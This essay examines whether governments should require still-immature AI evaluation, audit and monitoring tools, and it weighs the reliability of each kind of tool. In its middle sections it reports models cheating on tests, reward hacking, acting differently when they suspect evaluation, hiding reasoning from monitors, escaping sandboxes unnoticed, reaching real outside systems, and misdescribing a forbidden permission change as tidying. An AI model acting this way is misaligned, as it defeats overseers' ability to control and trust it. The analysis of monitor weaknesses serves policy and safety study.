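# Should governments wait for mature AI evaluation and monitoring tools before requiring them?

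## What does it mean to require a safety tool that is still unproven?

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence test their models before release and monitor how they behave afterwards. The debate centres on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Governments are deciding how much of this testing and monitoring to require, but the tools are still immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as "notoriously difficult" to construct evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Requiring such tools now may make flawed ones a legal requirement, while waiting may leave the public with no check on systems already in wide use. Policy researchers call this the evidence dilemma, because governments must either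 act early on weak evidence or wait for strong evidence that may come too late.

### Evaluation, monitoring, audit and certification

An AI agent that writes and runs code is a useful example for explaining evaluation and monitoring tools, because it can do damage without a person carrying out its advice. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an agent as a system that uses tools such as a web browser or a code executor, runs in a loop and decides for itself how to reach its goal. (The network joins government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union.) When someone asks a coding agent to fix a bug, it reads the files, changes them, runs commands, looks at the result and tries again.

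An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and companies usually run it before release. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one for hacking skill. In the tests behind AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an AI agent must find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated environment, by exploiting security holes or working out what a compiled program does. Rules limit which systems it may touch. An agent that finds the flag has shown some ability to break into computers. Finding out whether it would do so unasked takes a different kind of test.

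Monitoring means watching a system's actions, outputs or written reasoning while people are using it, in order to catch harmful behaviour. The coding tool Cursor, for example, has a feature that checks its agent's risky commands, such as one to delete data, before they run. The term is often used more broadly. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses it for any measurement after deployment and sorts these measurements into six kinds, from whether the system still works as intended to its large-scale effects on people.

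An audit is a check, usually by an outsider, of whether a company's tests, safeguards and claims are sound. In 2026, the audit firm Schellman reviewed Cursor's documented controls and the practices behind them, according to Cursor's own account (Moras, *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*). Audits vary greatly in depth. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest, which they consider the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

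Certification is a formal finding, by an authority or its delegate, that a product or tool meets a stated standard. Cursor's certificate, AIUC-1, followed the audit and two rounds of adversarial testing over several thousand scenarios, and Cursor must be retested at least every quarter to keep it. This is certification only in a loose sense, because a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, wrote the standard and no public authority backs the certificate. The security executive Lenny Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the same firm runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that the certificates make possible, while the vendor decides which agent to submit and picks the auditor. He still treats the certificate as useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents.

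These tools depend on one another. A certificate for a coding agent, for example, depends on an audit, which depends partly on test results, so a bad test makes both the audit and the certificate less reliable.

### What would make a tool "mature"

A tool's maturity covers at least six properties, and each can be checked separately. People who call the tools immature, or mature enough, seldom say which properties they mean.

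Validity, which is whether a test measures what it claims to measure, matters most. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study of ten popular agent benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. In that study, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. An agent could therefore get a respectable score on those tasks without any skill. Validity also includes coverage. A hacking test made up only of easy, well-known security holes would miss an agent that is good at finding new ones.

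A test is repeatable if a second run, or a second grader, gives the same result. One measure of agreement between graders is Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. High agreement does not make a test accurate. Caban notes that if a simulated customer behaves unlike real customers, every grader may give the resulting conversation the same score even though it misrepresents real behavior. Results can also vary between runs, since an AI agent may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Many test designers do not report enough to show how much this variation matters. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

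A test can also measure skill accurately in the laboratory but poorly predict behaviour in real use. Companies run most pre-release tests in controlled settings, which, as Rao and colleagues observe, cannot reproduce the variety of real use. Caban illustrates the size of the problem with a shopping benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. Agents' success rates shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer.

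A mature tool must also resist gaming by both the company and the model. Companies can tune a model to a known test, and Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, warn that scores distort what they were meant to track once they become targets. The obvious response is to keep test questions secret, and NIST has begun a programme that tests models on data they cannot have seen, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. Secrecy may not fully solve the problem, however. In Dave and colleagues' simulated market, withholding the test items narrowed the gap between scores and user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They acknowledge that the simulation provides hypotheses rather than evidence about real markets.

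Models can game tests too. Every model that AISI checked for cheating in its hacking tests attempted it some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or probing the test software for the answer. A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is, or may be, under test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It is a problem for safety tests because testers use a model's behaviour during the test to predict how it will behave elsewhere.

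Agreed standards are a property of the field more than of any single test. Without them, two companies can each report a "cyber evaluation" and mean different things. The International Network's July 2026 guidance provides some agreement on how to choose, run and debug automated tests, mostly tests of capability. It excludes tests of agents, of a model's tendencies and of safeguards, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents and refers readers to other guides. The shared guidance therefore gives the least help with the coding agent that a regulator might worry about most. NIST describes its own draft practices for automated benchmarks as preliminary. There is also no common unit. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks lack the traceable calibration of older measurement sciences, which ensures that a kilogram is the same in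 every laboratory.

Requiring a tool also means finding people who can apply it. Participants in the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on reported difficulty hiring people with the right skills. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them. A country therefore needs more than one well-staffed institute that can run a test properly before it can require that test of every developer.

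AISI's hacking test shows that a tool can do well on some of these counts and badly on others. Grading is easy to repeat, since the agent either produces the flag or does not. The test is plausibly valid as a measure of hacking skill, but only if someone checks that the agent did not cheat. AISI therefore has people read the records of its published evaluations by hand, and uses a second language model to flag suspicious runs. These checks protect validity but take skilled labour and time. A high score is also weak evidence of what the agent would do unprompted inside a customer's systems.

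Weaknesses can also build on one another, so a test made of tolerable parts can still be poor. Caban's rule of thumb is to multiply the shares of valid signal that remain after each weakness. As an illustration, suppose a test loses 30% of its valid signal because the tasks are badly chosen, 20% because simulated users are unrealistic and 25% because the graders err. By this rule, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%, of the signal remains.

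A safety tool also doesn't stay mature. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes how models reach near-perfect scores on a benchmark, after which the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Any plan to wait for proven tools therefore has to account for those tools becoming outdated as frontier models improve.

### Four duties a law can impose

Whether a tool is mature and whether the law should require it are different questions. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* notes that even with mature evaluations, some jurisdictions might leave them voluntary and others make them mandatory. A law can also attach a duty to an immature tool, and how sensible that is depends on the duty. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that validity has to be shown for the particular claim and use at issue,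 and "use" here includes what the law does with the result.

The lightest requirement is to disclose what was tested. A company releasing a coding agent, for example, would have to publish which tests it ran, on which version, and which risks it did not test for. This hardly depends on how good the tools are, because a company could comply by stating that it knows of no valid test for some danger, which would be useful to know. The main objections concern cost and confidential information.

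A law can go further and require the company to run a named kind of test and report the result. Such a law depends on the tool, because someone has to define the test closely enough that two companies do the same thing, and people have to be available to run it. The test need not predict real harm well, provided that readers treat the score as a rough sign. Otherwise it may create false assurance, where a good score makes readers confident even though the test could not have detected the danger. Legislators can also leave the test loosely defined. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) makes this complaint about the European Union's AI Act, arguing that it makes evaluation a legal obligation without settling what evaluation means technically.

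Reporting a bad result does not oblige anyone to act on it. Hatheway objected to an early American plan for government review on the grounds that reviewing a model without consequence is not meaningful oversight. Under a duty to act on the result, a company whose new agent finds far more flags than the last one might have to limit the agent's access to networks, monitor its commands more closely or notify a regulator. Such a duty needs a test with some real connection to risk, because a false alarm now costs money and a missed danger means that no one takes precautions. But the response can be proportionate to the evidence, so an uncertain result can lead to an inexpensive precaution or another test.

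The heaviest duty is a gate, under which the company may not release the model unless it passes. Nearly every part of maturity matters for a gate, and a borderline score has to become a yes or a no. The hacking test shows how errors can run in both directions. An agent passes a test for a dangerous ability by doing badly, so one that cheats its way to the flag looks more dangerous than it is, and the gate may block a fairly harmless product. If an agent recognises the test and holds back, the gate gives an official pass to a model that is more dangerous than it looks. Staffing also becomes critical, since a shortage of examiners would hold up every release. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes the model or the software around it.

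Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats such duties as stages. Companies first share the results of their own safety tests, independent bodies then run tests too, and eventually a regulator decides whether to authorise release. Caban applies a similar idea to agreement between graders, proposing a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory tests, 0.70 for scoring safety and risk, and 0.80 when a score decides deployment or regulatory compliance. Alpha measures only that agreement, so a test could clear the highest threshold and still measure the wrong thing. But the principle that a tool has to be better the more a law depends on its results also applies to the other parts of maturity.

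Monitoring fits the same scheme, except that a company cannot show before release what its monitor will catch in real use. A law can still require the company to have a monitor, report what the monitor finds and respond. The law could also bar release until the monitor catches a set share of planted attacks.

Whether a given test should be mandatory therefore depends on what the law would require. Someone could consistently support a law tomorrow that makes companies disclose the results of AISI-style hacking tests, and oppose for years any law that makes release depend on those results.

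### The main positions

Four positions recur in the debate, and they differ mostly over which duty should come first and when.

Some would wait, with no compulsory testing or auditing until accepted standards exist. TechNet, an American technology trade group, took this view of independent audits in a comment that NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records, calling it premature to mandate them. (NTIA is the US government's telecommunications and information agency.)

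Others would begin with voluntary testing. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed that companies first submit models to a new standards body by choice, and that passing its tests become compulsory once the tests had proved effective, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*.

Another camp would require companies to run the available tests now and disclose the results, but would not make release depend on passing. NTIA gave part of the rationale in 2024, when it argued that required independent evaluations, where warranted, check false claims and create incentives for better evaluation.

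The most demanding position is that governments should require AI models to pass safety tests now. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI* that he has called since 2023 for independent, ideally mandatory, testing before large-scale release. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models.

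## How far can today's AI tests and monitors be trusted?

All four positions rest on assumptions about how good the tools are today, and some tools are much better than others. Tests of hacking ability give fairly firm results, but tests of how a model tends to behave are much weaker, especially now that the newest models often detect signs that they are being tested.

### Hacking tests

AISI's hardest hacking test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike in AISI's earlier networks, the designers did not plant a way in. The agent starts without login credentials and must gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's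 hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 out of 11 runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in 12 out of 12. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Few AI tests give results this consistent, but the test did not measure quite what its designers intended. A configuration error in the network's router let both models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside, so the runs measured what an intruder can do once it has that access. The error got through even though a specialist security firm had helped build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had helped review its security design. AISI disclosed the error and plans a version of the test with two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

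It is harder to say how well the result predicts a real attack, because the simulation was easier to attack than a real network in some ways and harder in others. It had no human defenders, and AISI had turned off a built-in Windows protection because it worked badly in a simulated machine. But the network lacked the old, half-forgotten systems that can give real attackers a way in. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test should not be taken as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He still thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own.

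AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The score could rise with a human guide, better software around the model, or a larger budget of tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that AISI limited each task to 2.5 million tokens in its earlier tests of May 2026, and warned that this understated what the models could do. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens.

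A hacking test can give much stronger evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) list three assumptions testers must make before they treat a model's failure on a test as evidence of safety. They must assume that they have thought of every route to harm, that a model that fails the test task can't do the dangerous one, and that they have drawn out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the worry is a human criminal misusing the model. They see no clear way to do so when the worry is a model acting on its own, since it may find routes that no human considered.

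Outsiders also need to be able to check the test. The United States is building a classified benchmark for the same kind of skill. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that one official, the director of the National Security Agency, both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Outsiders could not catch an error like the one in AISI's router.

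### Tests of biological risk

Testers can let a model attack a simulated network, but they can't let it help someone make a pathogen, so companies use stand-in tasks. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic gave participants up to 16 hours to work with the model on a scenario about either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare earths. Experts then graded the participants' reports. Anthropic published the results in the model's system card, the document released with a model to describe its testing, and the blogger thezvi quotes them in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

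Some of the results look alarming. Thirteen of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have finished in the time allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

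These figures are much less reliable than a count of broken networks. They depend on people's guesses about what they would have managed without the model, which are a poor substitute for testing a second group without it. Each scenario had only 16 people, and some teams had software trouble largely unrelated to the model's ability. It is also unclear what score would have counted as too high, and a regulator could hardly approve or block models using a test with no stated pass mark. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its next biological-risk threshold. thezvi agrees, but asks what higher score would have crossed it and doubts that the method would catch a dangerous jump in advance.

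Knowledge tests are cheaper and easier to repeat, but we no longer learn much from them. The trade association techUK, summarising AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, says models' knowledge of chemistry and biology is already well beyond PhD level. Knowledge tests cannot show whether that knowledge lets a person without laboratory experience do something they otherwise could not, which remains uncertain.

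### Tests of deception and misaligned behaviour

Alignment evaluations test whether a model tends to deceive its users, break rules or cheat when nobody has told it to, whereas the tests discussed so far measure what a model can do. One common subject is reward hacking, in which a model pursues a high score and neglects the task the score was meant to measure. The security company Gray Swan tracks this across 25 scenarios, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

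The spread is wide enough that the test is probably detecting real differences, but comparisons between models with similar scores are less reliable. Gray Swan gives Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 the same rate, 4.1%. The pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) used a different set of traps in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* and found that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Both tests are described as measuring cheating, but only the second found a difference between these two models.

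Small changes to a test can also affect its results. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites work in which minor changes to a prompt's formatting that kept its meaning made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5% to 20%. Grading is also difficult. When peralice read the runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, the model's account of its work was so plausible that the grader seemed to be wrong. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed the numbers in its own code.

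### When the model suspects a test

A larger problem for behaviour tests is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) draws on its testing of models before release. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem, that evaluators were reading that text.

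A model may consider that it is being tested without acting on that thought. Anthropic has tried to measure when models do act on it, using tools that read a model's internal states and a judge that scores how far those states connect to what the model does. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice. For three earlier Claude models, the figures were 36%, 35% and 32%, as cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. A third measure counts only awareness that a model states openly. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that about 9% of transcripts contained such a statement in one evaluation of the older Claude Opus 4.7. The 96%, 43% and 9% figures come from different tests and measure different things, so they do not form a trend, although the rise from 32% to 43% on Anthropic's own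 scale may well be one.

How much models change their behaviour when they believe they are being tested is still in dispute. The most direct evidence comes from peralice, who added one line to a task to tell the model that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work covered one task and took a few days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

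*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several other studies, which disagree on how much thoughts about being tested affect a model's behavior. Schoen and colleagues found that adding such thoughts to a model's reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. Knecht and colleagues made a similar change in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and found little or no effect on their answers. Abdelnabi and Salem found that the size and direction of the effect varied by model.

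A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better or worse than it otherwise would. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it may behave worse because it believes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. Something like this may have happened in AISI's hacking tests in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 targeted two real software developers. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the model at one point judged the outside website to be real in its reasoning, yet it seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. A tester who knows only that a model was suspicious cannot tell whether to adjust the score up or down. Anthropic estimates neither the direction nor the size of the effect in the Mythos 5.2 system card, cheema complains.

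Models' awareness of being tested also makes it hard to tell whether safety training works. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an independent testing group, trained models not to scheme, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Covert behaviour fell, but the models also became better at recognising their situation, so *The Evaluation Differential* raises the possibility that part of the improvement came from awareness of the test. In follow-up work to the July tests, newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

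*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned testing so often that the results were unreliable. Declining was the honest response, but a law that required a pass or a fail would not have allowed it.

As partial remedies, researchers can alter a model's internal activity to make it treat a test more like real use, or examine that activity for signs that its behaviour does not show. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gave itself forbidden file permissions and described the clean-up as tidying, while internal readouts showed activity linked to concealment. These methods need deep access to the model, which for the leading closed models requires the company's cooperation.

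### What 300 clean runs are worth

Suppose a tester runs a model *n* times and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

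After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, so a model that carries out a million tasks could fail at 10,000 of them. To bring that upper limit down to one in a million, the tester would need about three million clean runs.

A dozen test runs can be enough to show that a model has a dangerous skill, but even hundreds are too few to show that it will almost never misbehave. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, which implies with 95% confidence that its success rate on that test is at least 78%, since a model with a 78% success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time.

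Even the 1% bound holds only if the runs resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to a single test than to 300, and Levy and Perl, who want regulators to certify AI on statistical bounds of this kind, accept that such bounds are only as good as the sampling behind them. Evaluation awareness is the worst case. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, and it suspects one in 96% of 300 runs. Only the other 12 runs show how it behaves when it does not suspect a test, and 12 clean runs leave a possible failure rate of up to 22%. If it suspects a test every time, extra runs add no information about that behaviour. AISI's 96% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, because a model can suspect a test without changing what it does. But unless testers measure how suspicion changes the model's behaviour, they do not know whether the right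 bound is 1%, 22% or something worse.

### Monitoring actions and reasoning

Monitoring avoids part of this difficulty by watching the model at real work. Usually, according to AISI, one frontier model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text used to plan them. AISI's December findings suggest that models are becoming less "monitorable", meaning that monitors are less able to catch them doing something undesirable.

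A monitor can read only the reasoning a model writes down, so AISI measured how hard a problem models can solve without writing out their working. GPT-6 Astra, without doing so, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no data on how often models do this in ordinary use.

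In another experiment, researchers asked models to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but did not read their reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, which the 45% excludes, so unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. It was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. These conditions favoured the model, but its success rate was still at least three times that of earlier models against the same kind of monitor.

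Access to an AI's written reasoning gives a monitor more information, but how much this helps depends on the case. Monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong, according to research covered in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026). OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told a monitor was watching. But when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with records of their own activity, their reasoning still revealed the attempts, and the evaluation group METR found no evidence that models had successfully falsified their reasoning.

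By December 2026, some of the properties that monitors rely on were weakening "faster than we anticipated", according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). AISI researchers had predicted the problem that May in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), which drew on 25 expert interviews. AISI sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself, but still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), which accompanies the December paper, calls the efficacy and limits of many monitoring techniques "poorly understood".

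Companies already monitor their own coding agents on a large scale. OpenAI monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), but the review comes about 30 minutes later. Anthropic also reviews sessions after they end, and people there read roughly thirty summaries a week. This kind of monitoring can detect a harmful action but often cannot prevent it. It is weakest just after a company switches to a new model, because the monitor still applies rules written for the old one.

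### Why a 99% accurate monitor can be wrong nearly every time

Suppose AI agents take 1,000,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a monitor catches 99% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will catch nearly all of the 10 harmful actions, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand will be genuine. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%.

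Having a second monitor review every alarm reduces the number of false ones. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are independent of the first's, about 100 false alarms remain alongside the 10 or so real ones. But two monitors built on similar models probably make some of the same mistakes, so the reduction is likely to be smaller.

Anthropic ran a search of this kind in 2026, after learning that Claude models had reached outside systems during hacking tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, just under 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the four incidents the company already knew about, with no others as serious. That is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts, too many for any human team to read. Finding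 all four known cases is encouraging, but the sample is so small that, by the arithmetic used for Zero Energy, the result is compatible with a detection rate as low as 47%.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 were tuned to miss as little as possible, and thezvi estimates in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that they fired on roughly 5% of a user's ordinary queries. When they fired, the user typically got an answer from a somewhat weaker model, which is annoying but bearable. If every alarm stopped a hospital's software or required a report to a regulator, even a 1% rate would be far too high.

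### Incident reports

Incident reporting starts from events that have already happened, so evaluation awareness affects it less than it affects a test, but someone still has to notice the events. iTnews reports that AISI learned of the July behaviour from a security alert, which showed a test machine connecting through an anonymising network, and shut the runs down within about an hour. It then reviewed about 40,000 old transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations.

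Anthropic's own search shows that a company can easily miss incidents even when it looks for them. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The scan missed a batch of runs that also had internet access, and a fourth incident, from January 2026, was found only in August. The total a company reports is therefore a minimum. The total also rises the harder a company searches, so the most thorough company may appear the most dangerous. A regulator comparing totals would need to know how each company searched.

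Responsibility can also be unclear. California already requires frontier developers to assess and report on catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. But public records do not show who inside the companies does this, according to Help Net Security's coverage of an analysis from the University of Oxford and the group SaferAI. Such gaps are easier to fix than those in behaviour tests, because a government can define an incident, set a deadline and require companies to keep records without first solving a scientific problem.

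### How quickly tests expire

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, reported in March 2026 that frontier models scored under 1%, while humans could solve all of its environments. In November, the foundation verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Models went from failing almost all of the test to nearly completing it in eight months, and the 30-point gap between setups shows that a score means little unless the developer also says how it ran the test.

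Coding tests have become less reliable in another way. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to measure whether models could fix real software problems. In February 2026, its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that the test was increasingly contaminated, meaning that models had seen some of the problems during training. Many of the tasks that OpenAI audited also rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The pass rate of frontier models on that test's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since had to audit it for flaws too.

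Safety tests can also become outdated quickly. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A model solved it the first time AISI used it. In May, AISI had estimated that models' performance on hacking tasks was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. At that pace, performance would more than double in the five months needed to build such a test.

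Once AI models beat a test for a dangerous skill, the test still shows that they have the skill, but it can no longer give early warning. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should state their assumptions and lapse automatically when those assumptions stop holding. Test results could do the same.

### Which tools are readiest

Tests of hacking ability are the most mature of these tools. They have objective grading and repeatable results, and a government body can run them without relying on the company's claims. Governments have good reason to demand precautions when a model scores high, but little reason to waive them when it scores low on a short or low-budget test.

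Incident reporting comes second. It needs less new science than the others and is based on what models did, but it gives no warning before the first harm and misses incidents that nobody detects.

Monitoring ranks third, though many would put it higher because companies already rely on it every day. It catches real misbehaviour and is worth having even when imperfect. But no one knows what share of cases it misses in real use, and AISI has found evidence that the newest models are harder to monitor than the previous ones. Today it is easier to defend requiring a monitor than requiring that the monitor catch a stated share of harmful actions.

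Biological-risk tests rank close behind. They address perhaps the gravest danger on the list, and their results inform expert judgement, but they use small groups of participants, stand-in tasks and thresholds that outsiders cannot check.

Tests for deception and misaligned behaviour are the least ready. They can expose bad behaviour, and a company that finds some should have to act on it. But a model may behave better when it detects signs of a test, and nobody can yet say how much this contributes to a clean result. For now, approving a model because it passed these tests would probably create false assurance.

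## What are the reasons for waiting, and how strong are they?

Most people who want governments to wait accept that AI could do serious harm, but they worry that a rule based on such weak tools would miss that harm and do damage of its own. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), traces the evidence dilemma to how fast AI changes and warns that responding too early risks entrenching policies that don't work.

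California faced the dilemma in 2024 with a bill called SB 1047. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, its developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and to put safeguards in place, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from the bill's author. Developers would also have had to send safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to switch off models they controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) explains.

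Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) warned that it could create "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. He objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". But he also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

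The veto is therefore only partly a case of waiting for evidence. Even perfect tests would not fix a bill that covers the wrong models. Wiener fairly complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The blogger thezvi adds in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having, disclosing and following a safety policy. On that reading, much of the bill depended little on how advanced testing was, although the attorney general's power to hold companies liable gave it more force than a disclosure law.

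### Rules written before anyone understands the risks

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also had mixed feelings about SB 1047. In his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains why his company had until then backed transparency laws but no stricter rules on testing. He cites the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily.

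In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought that AI might eventually help someone make biological weapons, or cause great harm by acting on its own. It did not know what form these dangers would take or how best to test for them. Amodei feared that a law written then would impose pointless work and miss the main risks. He says this happened with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy. When the company gave itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, by his account, items that mattered very little could end up taking 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the largest risks were missing from the list. The 95% is his impression, not a measurement, but he had every reason to want the list to work. A company can also rewrite its own list far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

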